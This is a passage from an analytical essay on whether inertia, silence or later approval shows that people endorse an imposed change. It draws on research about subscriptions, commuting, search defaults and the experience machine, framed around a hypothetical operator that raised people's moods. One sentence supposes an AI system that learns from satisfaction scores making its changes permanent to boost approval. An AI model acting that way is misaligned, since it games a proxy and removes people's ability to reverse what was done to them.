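People can leave an arrangement alone for years without deciding anything, but sometimes an outside event forces a decision. When a customer's bank card expires, for example, her film service can no longer charge it, and she has to renew or lose the service. A customer who was paying because she liked the service will probably renew, so if many customers leave at that moment, inertia had kept them paying.

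This reasoning works only if the event has nothing to do with how people feel about the arrangement. Someone who moves house may change gyms because the old one is now too far away. Card expiry is a better test because banks set the date years ahead, so customers whose cards expire in March should like the service about as much as those whose cards expire in June. Some customers leave every month anyway, so only departures above the usual rate are evidence of inertia.

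Those departures only roughly measure how many people wanted to leave. The count can be too low because some people miss the event. Suppose the operator of the mood system writes to the 970 people who never pressed undo, and 97 then press it. If only half of the 970 opened the letter, and the other half feel the same way, about 194 want their old mood back. The count can also be too high, because when an arrangement ends unless people act, some who would have liked to stay will fail to act. Others who leave may have been satisfied until the event led them to discover a better alternative.

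### When the bank replaces the card

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, used records from a large payment card network to study ten subscription services. Cancellation rates were much higher in months when customers' cards changed than in other months. When a card stops working, the service has to ask the customer for new payment details. Harford (2023), in *Netflix and bill*, explains that this request reminds many people of a subscription they had stopped thinking about, and they cancel at once.

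If everyone cancelled as soon as a service stopped being worth its price, people would cancel at the same rate in those months as in any others. Einav and colleagues used the difference to estimate how much sellers gain from inertia, with one model that attributes inertia to inattention and another to the effort of cancelling. On average, inertia roughly doubles what sellers earn from a given set of initial subscribers. If the price stays constant, this means that without inertia people would not have paid for about half of the months they did. Anyone who took a monthly payment as a sign that the customer still wanted the service would be wrong about half the time.

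In a 2023 version of the paper, which considered only inattention, Einav and colleagues estimated that inattention raised revenue by between 14% and more than 200%. About one payment in eight came from inattention at the low end, and about two in three at the high end. They also found more inattention among customers who had taken cash advances on their cards, which they treat as a sign of low financial sophistication.

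A graph in NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals*, a summary of the research, shows the share of customers still subscribed among those whose cards changed a year after they signed up. The share drops sharply when the cards change, then declines along the same trend as before, to about 35% after two years. If the new card had only brought forward cancellations that people were about to make, the line should have flattened for a while after the drop. It didn't, which suggests that many of those who left would otherwise have kept paying for a long time.

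However, a new card also reverses the default, because the subscription now ends if the customer does nothing. Some of those who left may have wanted to keep the service but did not get round to entering a card number. These customers had also chosen the service, unlike the 970 people whose mood the system raised.

### Two days without the usual route

In February 2014, a 48-hour strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems used travel-card records to find out whether commuters went back to their old routes afterwards (*The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, 2015 working paper, published in a journal in 2017). The sample was 18,113 people who had travelled in the morning rush hour on every normal working day over four weeks and on at least one strike day.

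The researchers compared commuters whose journeys the strike had disrupted with other commuters. They couldn't see who had been forced to change, so they tried several definitions of disruption. Their preferred definition counts anyone who left their usual route during the strike. By that definition, disrupted commuters were 5.7 percentage points less likely than the others to make their usual journey afterwards. When they defined disruption by whether a person's usual station had closed, the difference was only 0.9 points, probably because this definition misses people who had to change trains at a closed station.

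Among 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike, the share travelling differently on the last day of the data was 5.4 percentage points higher in the disrupted group than in the undisrupted group. The other definitions gave differences of 1.2 to 2.8 points. One commuter who had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf started from Elverson Road during the strike, alternated between the two routes for a while afterwards, and then settled on the new one.

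Disrupted commuters also ended up spending about 1% less time travelling than the others, or about 20 seconds on an average journey of 32 minutes. That average includes the large majority who went back to their old route. If the whole saving came from the 5% who switched, they had been losing an average of nearly seven minutes per journey without noticing.

These commuters had probably stayed on their old route because they didn't know a better one existed, not because they kept putting off a change. The Underground map distorts distances, and the effect of the strike was generally larger where the distortion was greater. Larcom and colleagues doubt that people were sensibly avoiding the trouble of looking. They calculate that this would make sense only if a commuter disliked trying the most promising new route for a single day as much as losing £380. So a commuter who didn't know about the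 better route could be satisfied with the old one without endorsing it.

The strike isn't a perfect experiment, because people willing to try another route may have been less attached to their old one. The data also end a week after the strike and don't include anyone who took up cycling. On the other hand, the trains were slow and crowded during the strike, so some commuters may have rejected routes they would have liked on a normal day.

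### Being asked, and being made to try

An experiment on search engines separated the effect of asking people to choose one from the effect of making them try an alternative. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited American computer users in spring 2024 and recorded their searches for two months with a browser extension. Of the 1,461 people who kept the extension to the end, 96% had been using Google and the rest Microsoft's Bing.

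The researchers asked one randomly chosen group which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. Only 1.2% of the Google users chose Bing. If people's choices after an interruption show what they prefer, nearly all of these users were satisfied with Google. Of the few Bing users in the group, 14% switched to Google, but that was only four or five people.

The researchers offered another group of Google users money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose a search engine with no further payment. Of those offered $10, 58% switched, and 33% of those who switched kept Bing. So about 19% of the people offered $10 ended up choosing Bing, compared with 1.2% of those who were simply asked to choose. In a later survey of people who had kept Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected, and only 5% said they had always wanted to use it. Many Google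 users who chose Google without trying Bing were relying on an untested low opinion of Bing.

A third group comes closest to the mood case. The researchers offered these Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. After the two days, they received no further instructions or money, and they knew how to change the setting back. Bing's share of their searches fell from 100% to 66% after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months.

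The researchers then asked a random sample of those still using Bing why they hadn't gone back. 38% said they wanted to keep it, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort. The rest gave other reasons, and people could choose more than one.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much silence proves. Suppose 100 people accepted the offer, and 46 of them were still using Bing after two months. If 38% of the 46 preferred it, that makes 17 people. Suppose also that nobody who came to prefer Bing went back to Google:

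| | Went back to Google | Still using Bing | Silence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer Bing | 0 | 17 | 100% |
| Do not prefer Bing | 54 | 29 | 35% |

The likelihood ratio is 100 ÷ 35, or about 2.9, so silence is much better evidence here than in the drug plans, where the ratio was about 1.02. Silence raises the chance that a person prefers Bing from 17% to 37%. But most of the silent people still didn't prefer Bing, because so few of the original 100 did.

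Waiting longer would not have changed the result much. Bing's share of searches in this group levelled off after about four weeks, and the researchers' model implies that about a third of users never reconsider their search engine. In the model, switching costs are also close to zero, so making it easier to go back would hardly have affected these people.

Allcott and colleagues also used the model to simulate larger changes. If every browser came with Bing as the default, consumers would lose the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many would keep using Bing despite strongly preferring Google. If browsers started with Bing but later required everyone to choose a search engine once, consumers would avoid nearly all of that loss.

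The participants were paid survey takers on desktop computers, younger and better educated than the average American. The final sample included only 136 people from the group with the two-day offer. Microsoft supplied some of the data, three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had done litigation consulting for Google. Still, people use a search engine every day and can easily replace it, so they should be more likely to reverse an unwanted change to it than most other unwanted changes.

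### Leaving a job on the toss of a coin

People who stay in a job or a relationship usually know that they could leave, and many have thought about it at length. In 2013 the economist Steven Levitt set up a website for people who couldn't make up their minds. Users chose a question such as "Should I quit my job?" and the site tossed a virtual coin. It then told them either to make the change or to leave things as they were for at least two months. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) analyses 22,511 tosses, with follow-up surveys after two and six months.

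People whose coin toss came up for making a change were about 25 percentage points more likely to have made it after two months than those whose toss came up for staying put. For important decisions, such as leaving a job or partner, the difference was 11 points. Among the few who had said before the toss that they were certain to make a change, about 20% had not done so two months later even when the toss came up for change, and more than half had not when it came up for staying put.

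Levitt wanted to know whether changing made people better off. Those who changed differed in many ways from those who didn't, so he compared people by the result of their coin toss, which was random. After six months, those whose toss came up for an important change were on average about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale than those whose toss came up against one. Only about 11% of the first group had changed because of the coin. If the coin affected happiness only through the change itself, that 11% accounts for the whole difference, and they gained an average of about 0.24 ÷ 0.11, or 2.2 points.

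That is a large gain, and there should have been none if people were deciding well. Someone willing to let a coin decide must think the two options are about equally good, so on average she should do equally well with either. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about changing their lives. Among people this undecided, staying was poor evidence that they were better off not changing.

The estimate is fragile, however. Its standard error is 0.65 points, and the gain in happiness wasn't clear after two months or for minor decisions such as dyeing one's hair. For leaving a job, the estimated gain after six months was 5.2 points, more than half the scale. That is hard to believe, and it rests on a coin that changed only about 7% of decisions. People may also have felt better just because something had settled the matter for them.

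Many participants never answered the surveys, and those who did may not be typical. In an earlier version of the paper, Levitt checked this using reports from participants' friends and found that about 86% of those who had followed the coin completed the two-month survey, compared with 80% of those who hadn't. He thinks this difference exaggerates the coin's influence on behaviour more than its effect on happiness. The participants were also mostly young, male, well-educated fans of his popular economics books, and all of them already had doubts. People who were content in their jobs had no reason to visit the site, so we can't learn from the experiment how many people stay because they are satisfied.

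### The people who stayed

Many people went back to their old arrangement after an interruption. About 95% of the commuters disrupted by the strike didn't switch to a new route, and two-thirds of the people who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks went back to Google. The commuters had tried an alternative but had little time to compare routes, and some may have returned out of habit. The search engine users had tried both options and had clear instructions for choosing either, so their return to Google is good evidence that they endorsed it.

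Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share of searches to 31%, but offering $25 raised it only to 74%, so some people wouldn't leave Google even for a substantial payment. When researchers only asked Google users to choose a search engine, 98.8% stayed with Google. This is weaker evidence of a preference, since the paid trial showed that some such people would choose differently after trying Bing. The third of subscribers who were still paying after two years had renewed at least once, but they might since have forgotten about the service again.

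An interruption can therefore make silence much more informative. If the operator required all 970 people, including Ben, to choose between the two moods, and nearly everyone chose the new one, ordinary inertia would no longer be a good explanation.

### What an interruption cannot reveal

Carla would also have to choose, and she would choose to stay, because having to answer overcomes forgetfulness and delay but would not bring back her objection to the change.

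Suppose that half of 1,000 people endorse the new mood. Of the other 500, 300 are like Carla and 200 have ordinary inertia. When the operator makes everyone choose, 180 of the 200 go back to their old mood and everyone else keeps the new one. If the operator knows that such an interruption prompts 90% of people with ordinary inertia to leave, it will divide 180 by 0.9 and conclude that 200 people don't endorse the change. It will estimate that 80% endorse it, when only 50% do. It will also be more confident in this estimate than in one based on unused buttons, because everyone has now made an active choice.

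The search engine experiment contains a mild version of this problem. Of the people who chose to keep Bing after the paid trial, 57% said they had got used to it. Perhaps they had learned to use it well, which would be a good reason to stay. But using it for two weeks may also have changed what they liked, or made Google feel unfamiliar. Allcott and colleagues found that these explanations led to similar predictions about market shares, so they had little need to decide between them. The operator does need to decide, because it wants to know whether people approve of the new mood or have only lost the wish to change it.

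The strike took commuters off their usual route for two days, whereas a letter would reach Carla while the new mood was still affecting her. If the operator restored her old mood for a fortnight before asking, her objection might return. But if the change had a lasting effect on her motivation, she could still choose the new mood afterwards, and the operator would again count her as an endorser.

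## Would people enter a state that they would not leave?

People prompted by letters, strikes or expired bank cards are judging an arrangement they already live with. An operator could also ask whether they would have chosen it before they entered it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, by stimulating her brain while she floated in a tank. He asked whether she should plug in for life.

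The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Experience Machine*, quotes a 1989 version of the thought experiment that removes several practical reasons for refusing. Trustworthy aliens run the machines, everyone else can use one too, and people who plug in forget that they did. Most people still refuse. In Weijers (2014), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 first-year students (84%) chose real life when asked Nozick's original question. In Hindriks and Douven (2018), *Nozick's experience machine*, which used a shorter version, 71% chose real life.

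Many philosophers took such refusals as a refutation of hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. If hedonism were true, the machine would offer a better life. Since most people turn it down, the argument goes, they must care about contact with reality, and the best explanation of why so many people care about it is that it is good for them. The argument needs that last step because the fact that most people value something doesn't prove that it is valuable. But a better explanation of the refusals may be that everyone who refused would have had to give up the life they already had.

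### Finding out that you are already inside

In 1994, Adam Kolber suggested reversing the question and asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, put this question to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy and published the results in 2010. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the students imagined that a man turned up one Saturday morning and explained that, because of a mix-up, their whole life so far had been a computer program. They then had to say whether they wanted him to unplug them.

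When the man said nothing about participants' real lives, 54% wanted to leave. When he said that they were really in a maximum security prison, 13% did, and when he said that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. De Brigard also tried a version in which the man says that real life is nothing like the life they have known, and 41% chose to leave. Basil Smith later ran a similar survey with a more varied sample from two countries. It stressed that people would have to start their lives afresh, and 29% chose to leave.

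| Present life | What the person learns about the other life | Chose real life |
|---|---|---|
| Real | The machine offers any experience she likes | 84% |
| Machine | Nothing | 54% |
| Machine | Real life is nothing like the life so far | 41% |
| Machine | She would have to start afresh | 29% |
| Machine | She is a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Machine | She is in prison | 13% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the 84% only with the 13%, which makes the effect of the starting point look enormous. But someone can prefer a pleasant illusion to prison without being attached to the illusion, and the 13% is only 3 students out of 24. The Monaco version is better evidence. Half of the participants stayed, although people who cared only about reality would have left, and so would people who cared only about pleasure, if they thought a millionaire artist had more fun than they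 did.

If De Brigard's students were like Weijers's, at least 30 in every 100 would refuse to enter the machine but would stay if they were already in it. This figure is rough because the two groups were on different continents and De Brigard never asked his students Nozick's original question.

Nobody in these surveys could forget to answer, both lives were equally easy to choose, and no machine had dulled anyone's wish to leave. So people can favor the state they are in without either ordinary or induced inertia. As with the Californian electricity customers, a person's stated preference for her new mood may reflect only which mood she has, even if she would have turned it down beforehand.

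### Taking the present life out of the question

Weijers tried to write a version in which neither life was the person's current one. A stranger called Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences. He must now choose to live permanently in one or the other. About 55% of 77 students thought the machine would be better for him.

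That is a shift of about 40 points from the answers to Nozick's question, but not all of it comes from attachment to the present life. About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored its rules, such as a fear that it would break down, and rewording the scenario to reduce such distractions accounts for about 16 points. Choosing for a stranger accounts for another 12, and splitting his past equally between the two lives accounts for the last 12. In an earlier trial with slightly different wording, the equal split also shifted answers by 12 points.

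People can answer differently when they choose for someone else, even if nothing else changes. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, notes that in existing surveys some people who refused the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Löhr then tested philosophers and found them only slightly more consistent than other people.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Boris's machine life is also far more enjoyable, so people who chose it may value reality but value pleasure more. When Rowland gave 81 people a version in which both lives would be equally happy, 73 chose reality for Boris. The survey had no option for "it makes no difference", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a serious flaw. Rowland replies that people also explained their answers, and only one of the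 73 said the choice made no difference. But even someone who thinks reality probably doesn't matter would choose it if Boris lost no happiness by it, so the result doesn't show how much people care about reality.

A mood change is less drastic than moving into a machine, because people keep their friends, their work and their view of the world. Hindriks and Douven tested a case closer to a mood change by offering people a pill that produces pleasant experiences, and 53% accepted it, compared with 29% for the machine. So the operator can't assume that people who refuse the machine would also refuse a better mood.

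### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord proposed two tests for status quo bias that consist only of questions. They wrote mainly about raising intelligence, but also mentioned applying the tests to emotional well-being.

Suppose a woman's everyday mood averages 6 out of 10, and she thinks that raising it to 7 would be bad for her overall. In the reversal test, we ask her whether lowering it to 5 would be good. If she says yes, she is consistent, because she thinks a lower mood is better. If she says that 5 would also be worse, she is claiming that 6 is better than the levels near it. That may be true, but few points on a scale are better than all those near them, and it would be a coincidence if her mood happened to be at one. So it is up to her to explain why 6 is best. If she can't, we have reason to suspect that she prefers 6 because it is her current level.

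The operator can put the same question to someone whose mood it has already raised from 6 to 7 and who wants to stay there, by asking whether she would like 8. If she thinks both 6 and 8 would be worse, she is claiming that the operator happened to find her best level. The German patient with electrodes in his brain did not claim that three volts was his best level, since he asked for more the next day.

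The test is weaker for large changes. The best level plausibly lies somewhere between 3 and 9, so a person at 6 who rejects both has much less to explain than one who rejects both 5.9 and 6.1.

### The double reversal test

A person might accept that 6 isn't the best level but still think that moving away from it would be too much trouble or too risky. The double reversal test is meant to cover these reasons as well. In Bostrom and Ord's story, a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Adapted to mood, it goes like this:

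1. A chemical in the water will lower everyone's mood from 6 to 5, and nobody can remove it. A safe treatment permanently raises mood by one point. Should people take it? Most would presumably say yes, since it keeps them at 6.
2. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear. The treatment still works, so everyone's mood will rise to 7 unless somebody acts. Should people take something to hold it down at 6?

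If the woman answers yes and then no, she is content to end up at 7 with the treatment still working, which is the state she refused when somebody simply offered to raise her mood. Bostrom and Ord explain that "the status quo" can mean either the present level or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. In the original question, both meant staying at 6. In the second step, her present level is 6 but her mood will rise to 7 if nobody intervenes, and she no longer insists on 6. Unless she can find a relevant difference between the two cases, she has a strong reason to think that raising her mood would have been good from the start.

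The test compares only consequences. She might think that 7 is a perfectly good mood and still object to an AI system altering it without her permission. Bostrom and Ord deliberately leave such objections aside, so the test can't show that hers is a bias.

### Good reasons for refusing both ways

Some people can pass the reversal test by explaining why they would refuse a change in either direction. One reason is the burden of the transition. Bostrom and Ord's example is the United States, which might sensibly keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better. Suppose that getting used to a higher or lower mood lowers a woman's well-being by 20 points. She will rightly refuse a raised mood that is worth 10 points more to her than her old one, and if she already has it, she will rightly keep it even if it is worth 10 points less. So her refusal both to enter and to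 leave shows only that the difference is worth less than 20 points to her. But the loss happens once, while the benefit continues. If the better mood were worth even one point a week, it would make up for the loss in 20 weeks.

Risk is another reason to refuse a change, if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, now lists risk aversion alongside status quo bias as a possible explanation of why people refuse the machine. It could also explain why they refuse to leave, since the students in most of his versions knew little or nothing about the life outside. It is a weaker explanation for the 970, who have lived with both moods, although some may not remember the old one well.

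Smith argued that people may also refuse to leave the machine because they want to keep their relationships, and that this may be a sensible choice for them. *Experience machine experiments* treats this as an unresolved alternative to the bias explanation. For example, a woman whose mood the system raised may have started going out, and met and married a man as a result. If she thinks her old mood would put the marriage at risk, she has a reason to keep the new one that she didn't have before the change. Her choice doesn't count as bias under the tests, because she is no longer choosing between the same things as before.

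A fourth reason is that her moods fit her life. She feels low after a funeral and cheerful at a party, and she thinks any artificial shift, up or down, would spoil this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the pill, describing the choice as one between pleasure and having appropriate feelings. In the double reversal test, she could show that she means this by taking the treatment while the chemical was lowering her mood and wanting to stop its effect once the chemical had gone. Someone who gave this reason but was happy to let her mood rise to 7 would need to explain further.

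### Attachment as a reason

Some philosophers think that preferring what one already has needs no such excuse. In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. A person can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not just for the amount of value in it. She can also value it for its special relation to her. A man may keep his father's watch when a shop offers him a better one, without believing that his father's is better.

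Nebel argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that status quo bias is therefore fully rational in some cases. *Against Conservatism About Value* replies that we already know people irrationally favor the present state, and that views like Cohen's just turn this tendency into a theory. This is a reason to distrust the intuitions that support the view, but it doesn't show that the man is wrong about the watch.

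Bostrom and Ord don't count fondness for a mug as bias, and they accept that people's feelings about a change are among its consequences. The bias they test for is the mistaken judgement that one option is better because it is the present one. Whether their tests apply to the woman therefore depends on what she claims. If she says that 7 is a better mood than 6, would have said the opposite a year ago, and can't point to anything she has learned or built since, the tests give good grounds for suspecting bias. If she says only that the mood is hers now and she has grown fond of it, she isn't making the kind of judgement they test for.

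Cohen's defence applies less clearly to a mood that is a year old. A woman might have valued her lifelong melancholy as the particular temperament it was, and the operator replaced it. If she now values her cheerfulness in the same way, she may understand the alternative and judge that the change should stay, which is an endorsement. But her reason depends on already having the new mood, so it doesn't justify the operator raising the mood of another million people, who may be just as attached to the moods they have.

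## Do people come to approve of changes they did not choose?

An operator who can't interpret 970 unused buttons could ask the 970 people what they think of their new mood. Their answers would be better evidence than silence in one way, because even Ben would have to think about the change to reply. But these people have lived with the change for a year, and people tend to think better of things once they have them. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) gives several examples from earlier research. Voters see more strengths in a candidate they opposed once the candidate has won. High-school students become acutely aware of a college's weaknesses when it rejects them. The voters had not chosen the winner, who had presumably changed little since the day before the election.

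Suppose that half of 1,000 people endorse the mood change, and all 500 say in a survey that they approve of it. Suppose 400 of the other 500 also say they approve, some because they have got used to the mood and some, like Carla, because nothing about it bothers them any more. Then 900 people approve, and 56% of them endorse the change. An approving answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, slightly better than the 1.09 for silence. The more people approve without endorsing the change, the less the operator can trust the survey.

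### Photographs that students could not swap

Gilbert and Ebert recruited 64 Harvard students for a photography course presented as research into teaching methods. Each student took 12 photographs of things that mattered to them at Harvard, printed two, and had to give one away, supposedly for the project's files in England. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that they could swap the prints over the next few days, and that someone would phone before the deadline to check. They told the others that the choice was final.

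Some students only predicted how they would feel about their prints four days later, and they expected the chance to swap to make no difference. The rest kept one print and compared the two again about three days later. Their preference for the print they had kept had grown more if their choice was final than if they could still swap.

Only one student took the chance to swap, but the students who could swap were less attached to their prints than those who couldn't. Someone who only counted swaps would have missed this and concluded that the students were happy with their prints, as perhaps they were. The students didn't notice the effect either. When the researchers asked how glad they were to be in their group rather than the other, both groups gave almost the same answer. The difference in attachment was still there after eleven days, when the deadline had passed, though the statistical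 evidence was a little weaker by then.

Only 25 students lived with their choice and stayed in the analysis. They also knew before choosing whether they could change their minds, so those with a final choice may have chosen more carefully. A second study avoided this second problem. Sixty students ranked nine art posters and could take home a copy of their third or fourth favourite. The experimenter waited until they had chosen to tell them that they could swap at any time in the next month, or that they couldn't swap at all. Half the students again made predictions. The others wrote about the posters for 15 minutes and ranked them again. On average, the chosen poster rose 0.7 places among students who couldn't swap and did not rise among those who could.

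Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people who dislike something first try to change it, and look for reasons to like it only when they find that they can't. Someone who has bought a tiny sports car and can't return it enjoys how snug it is, while someone who can still return it wonders whether it is too small. They also mention the psychologist David Myers's suggestion that the possibility of divorce may have made Americans less content to stay married. As divorce became easier, the average satisfaction of couples who stayed together fell year after year, though it should have risen as the unhappiest couples left. Many other things changed in those decades, so this is only a suggestion.

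### What this means for an undo button

Later researchers seem to have tested this explanation instead of repeating the photography course. In three studies, *Reversible decisions* (2013) found that people think of the chosen option's good points more readily when the decision is final. *Keeping one's options open* found that people keep the subject of a decision in mind while they can still change it, which takes up some of their working memory, and that they regret reversible decisions more. A review, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), calls the evidence that reversible decisions lower satisfaction unequivocal. Ang, Liu and Davvetas (2020), in *Reversibility*, found the effect when people choose based on quality, but question whether it holds for every kind of decision.

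If the effect carries over to moods, people with an undo button will be somewhat less content than people without one. An operator that compared the two groups might conclude that the button was harmful and remove it, and satisfaction would then rise. An AI system that learned from satisfaction scores would have the same incentive to make its changes permanent. But the poster itself was no better when the choice was final, and part of the extra liking came from having no alternative. Approval from people who can still go back is therefore better evidence about the mood itself than approval from people who can't.

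The button is probably worth having despite its drawback. Gilbert and Ebert accept that being able to reverse a decision is valuable when people know little about the consequences and could be making a dreadful mistake, which describes the mood change well. When they described the poster study to 89 other students, 66% wanted to be in the group that could swap. That preference looks mistaken if the students cared only about liking their poster, but they may also have wanted the freedom for its own sake. The drawback may also shrink with time. The photography study followed people for only eleven days, but by the end of a year Ben has forgotten that his button is in the drawer.

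Gilbert and Ebert also believe that stores accept returns only because they know that the vast majority of dissatisfied customers will never bring anything back. They offer no figures for this, but a store that believes it would not treat a low return rate as evidence that its customers are satisfied.

### Does choosing a thing make people like it more?

A letter that made all 970 people choose between the two moods would overcome Ben's delay. But if choosing something makes people like it more, the letter would also produce some of the approval that appeared in a later survey.

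Since a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm, psychologists have believed that choosing between things changes how much people like them. In the usual version, people rank a set of things, choose between two that they ranked close together, and rank the set again. The chosen item typically rises and the rejected one falls. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Anything good about the rejected item conflicts with having rejected it, so people come to think less of it.

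Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the rankings would spread apart in this way even if nobody's tastes changed. A student might rank 15 art prints and put a Chagall 7th and a Renoir 9th, although on most days she would put the Renoir ahead. When asked to choose between them, she takes the Renoir, and in the second ranking she places it higher. Her choice reflected a preference she already had, which her first ranking had missed, but the change in rank makes it look as though choosing the Renoir made her fonder of it.

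Some experiments compare the choosers with a control group that ranks the items twice and never chooses. This doesn't solve the problem, because researchers drop the choosers who picked their lower-ranked item, on average about a quarter of them, while the control group still contains the people who would have done the same.

Chen and Risen tested their argument on 80 students, who ranked 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints before the second ranking, as usual. The other half chose after it, and didn't know beforehand that they would be asked to. On average, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, where the choice came too late to have moved them. About four-fifths of the apparent effect of choosing therefore appeared before any choice was made.

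The remaining 0.45 places could be chance, but the study is too small to rule out a real effect of one place or more. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi found an error in the proof behind Chen and Risen's criticism, but showed that a restricted form of its result holds. The experiment doesn't depend on the proof, and psychologists later redesigned their studies to avoid the problem the criticism raised.

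Chen and Risen were right that the old experiments proved little, but those redesigned studies found that choosing does raise liking. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 of them, with 2,191 participants, and estimated an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign of publication bias. An earlier meta-analysis estimated the effect at 0.26.

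### Reasons for a choice they never made

Other researchers mislead people about what they chose. In experiments by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people pick whichever of two faces they find more attractive, and the experimenter uses a card trick to hand them the other one. Many don't notice and go on to explain why they preferred it, an effect called choice blindness. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reviews this and similar work. In these studies, people typically rate an option more highly once they believe they chose it, even when they had no say in it. Chen and Risen's objection can't explain a shift towards a face that someone had just turned down.

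If the operator asked the 970 people why they approve of the new mood, many could probably give good reasons. Anna kept the change because of her reasons, but someone who had never considered the matter might come up with equally detailed ones on the spot and believe them.

One theory of how this happens is that people infer their own preferences from their behaviour, as they would a stranger's. Alós-Ferrer and Granic give the example of a shopper who isn't sure whether she likes a shampoo. She remembers buying it but forgets that it was on offer, so she concludes that she must have had a good reason and buys it again. Ben might likewise receive the operator's survey, remember that he has had an undo button for a year and never pressed it, and conclude that he must be happy with his mood. If the operator then treated his answer as further evidence of endorsement, it would be counting the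 unused button twice.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic doubt that such effects matter much when people know exactly what they are choosing, and tested this using gambles for money. One gamble, for example, paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Participants first saw such a gamble beside either a plainly worse one, leading them to choose it, or a plainly better one, leading them to reject it. The researchers assigned these comparisons at random, so whether people chose or rejected the gamble did not depend on their tastes. Everyone then chose between the original gamble and a new one that was better in some ways and worse in others.

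The researchers repeated this for eight pairs of gambles. The analysis included 586 participants, after excluding 132 people who had picked a plainly worse gamble at least once. Participants who had earlier chosen the original gambles picked them again in 6.05 of the 8 pairs on average, and those who had earlier rejected them picked them in 6.02, so the earlier choices made no detectable difference. But choosing between a good gamble and an obviously worse one leaves nothing to regret, so the experiment doesn't cover the hard choices that are supposed to cause dissonance. Moods also differ from gambles in having no listed prizes or probabilities. People have to work out how much they like a mood, as they do with a face or an art print.

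People can also come to approve of a change without feeling that they acted freely. In another classic dissonance experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and the theory predicts that their opinion will shift if they felt free to refuse. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a recent replication in many laboratories, led by David Vaidis and Willem Sleegers. Opinions shifted whether or not people had a choice, perhaps because people found their own arguments persuasive. The replication's own report, *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, concludes that the method may not provide robust evidence for dissonance.

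### Patients admitted against their will

The nearest medical parallel to the mood change is compulsory admission to a psychiatric hospital. Doctors impose it, and the treatment affects the same mind that later judges it. When researchers follow up, some patients say the admission was right and others still object. The first group's approval is at least evidence of what they now think, though whether it could justify the admission is a separate, moral question.

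It is hard to tell why some patients later approve of an admission they did not choose. A woman who believed her neighbours were poisoning her may have recovered and realised that she had been ill, which she couldn't have known at the time. Another patient may agree because she wants to make peace with the relatives who called the doctor, or because she expects to need the hospital again. Patients may also approve because a past admission can't be undone, since Gilbert and Ebert's students came to like most what they couldn't change.

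A former patient is in one respect a better witness than Carla, who has to judge her new mood while she is in it. By the time researchers ask, the former patient may be at home and off the drugs, so she can judge the treatment without being under its influence.

The people who don't answer can matter as much as those who do. Suppose a hospital compulsorily admits 1,000 patients, and researchers reach 600 of them three months later, of whom 360 approve. The approval rate among those reached would be 60%, but the true rate for all 1,000 would be 36% if none of the missing 400 approved and 76% if all of them did. If they were half as likely to approve as the others, it would be 48%. Patients who feel wronged may avoid anyone connected with the hospital, and patients who have recovered may want to forget about it, so we can't safely guess whether the missing patients are more or less likely to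 approve. Some of the 970 wouldn't answer a survey either, and most of those would probably be Bens. The survey would also leave out the 30 people who had pressed undo, who are the least likely to approve.

### Learning or rationalising

People who come to approve of a change may have learned something by living with it, or they may have found reasons to like whatever is in place. Some results from the earlier experiments suggest learning. Some people kept Bing because it was better than they had expected, and some Afghan employees apparently found that they could afford to save. Both groups had learned something that gave them a reason to keep the arrangement.

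The poster study supports rationalising as the explanation. Both groups spent the same 15 minutes with the same posters, and learning that a choice is final gives no information about how good a poster is, yet students with a final choice liked theirs more. The swapped faces also support rationalising, since people approved of whatever the experimenter handed them. The students may really have enjoyed their posters more, but they would probably have grown fonder of the other poster if they had been stuck with that one, so their liking is poor evidence that they had the right one.

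These effects are also fairly small. Students moved a poster they already ranked third or fourth up by less than one place out of nine. Rationalising could plausibly lead someone who was nearly indifferent between her two moods to approve of the new one, but it is a less convincing explanation for someone who hated the idea beforehand and now approves wholeheartedly. If many of the 970 had changed their minds that completely, learning would be a better explanation than rationalising.

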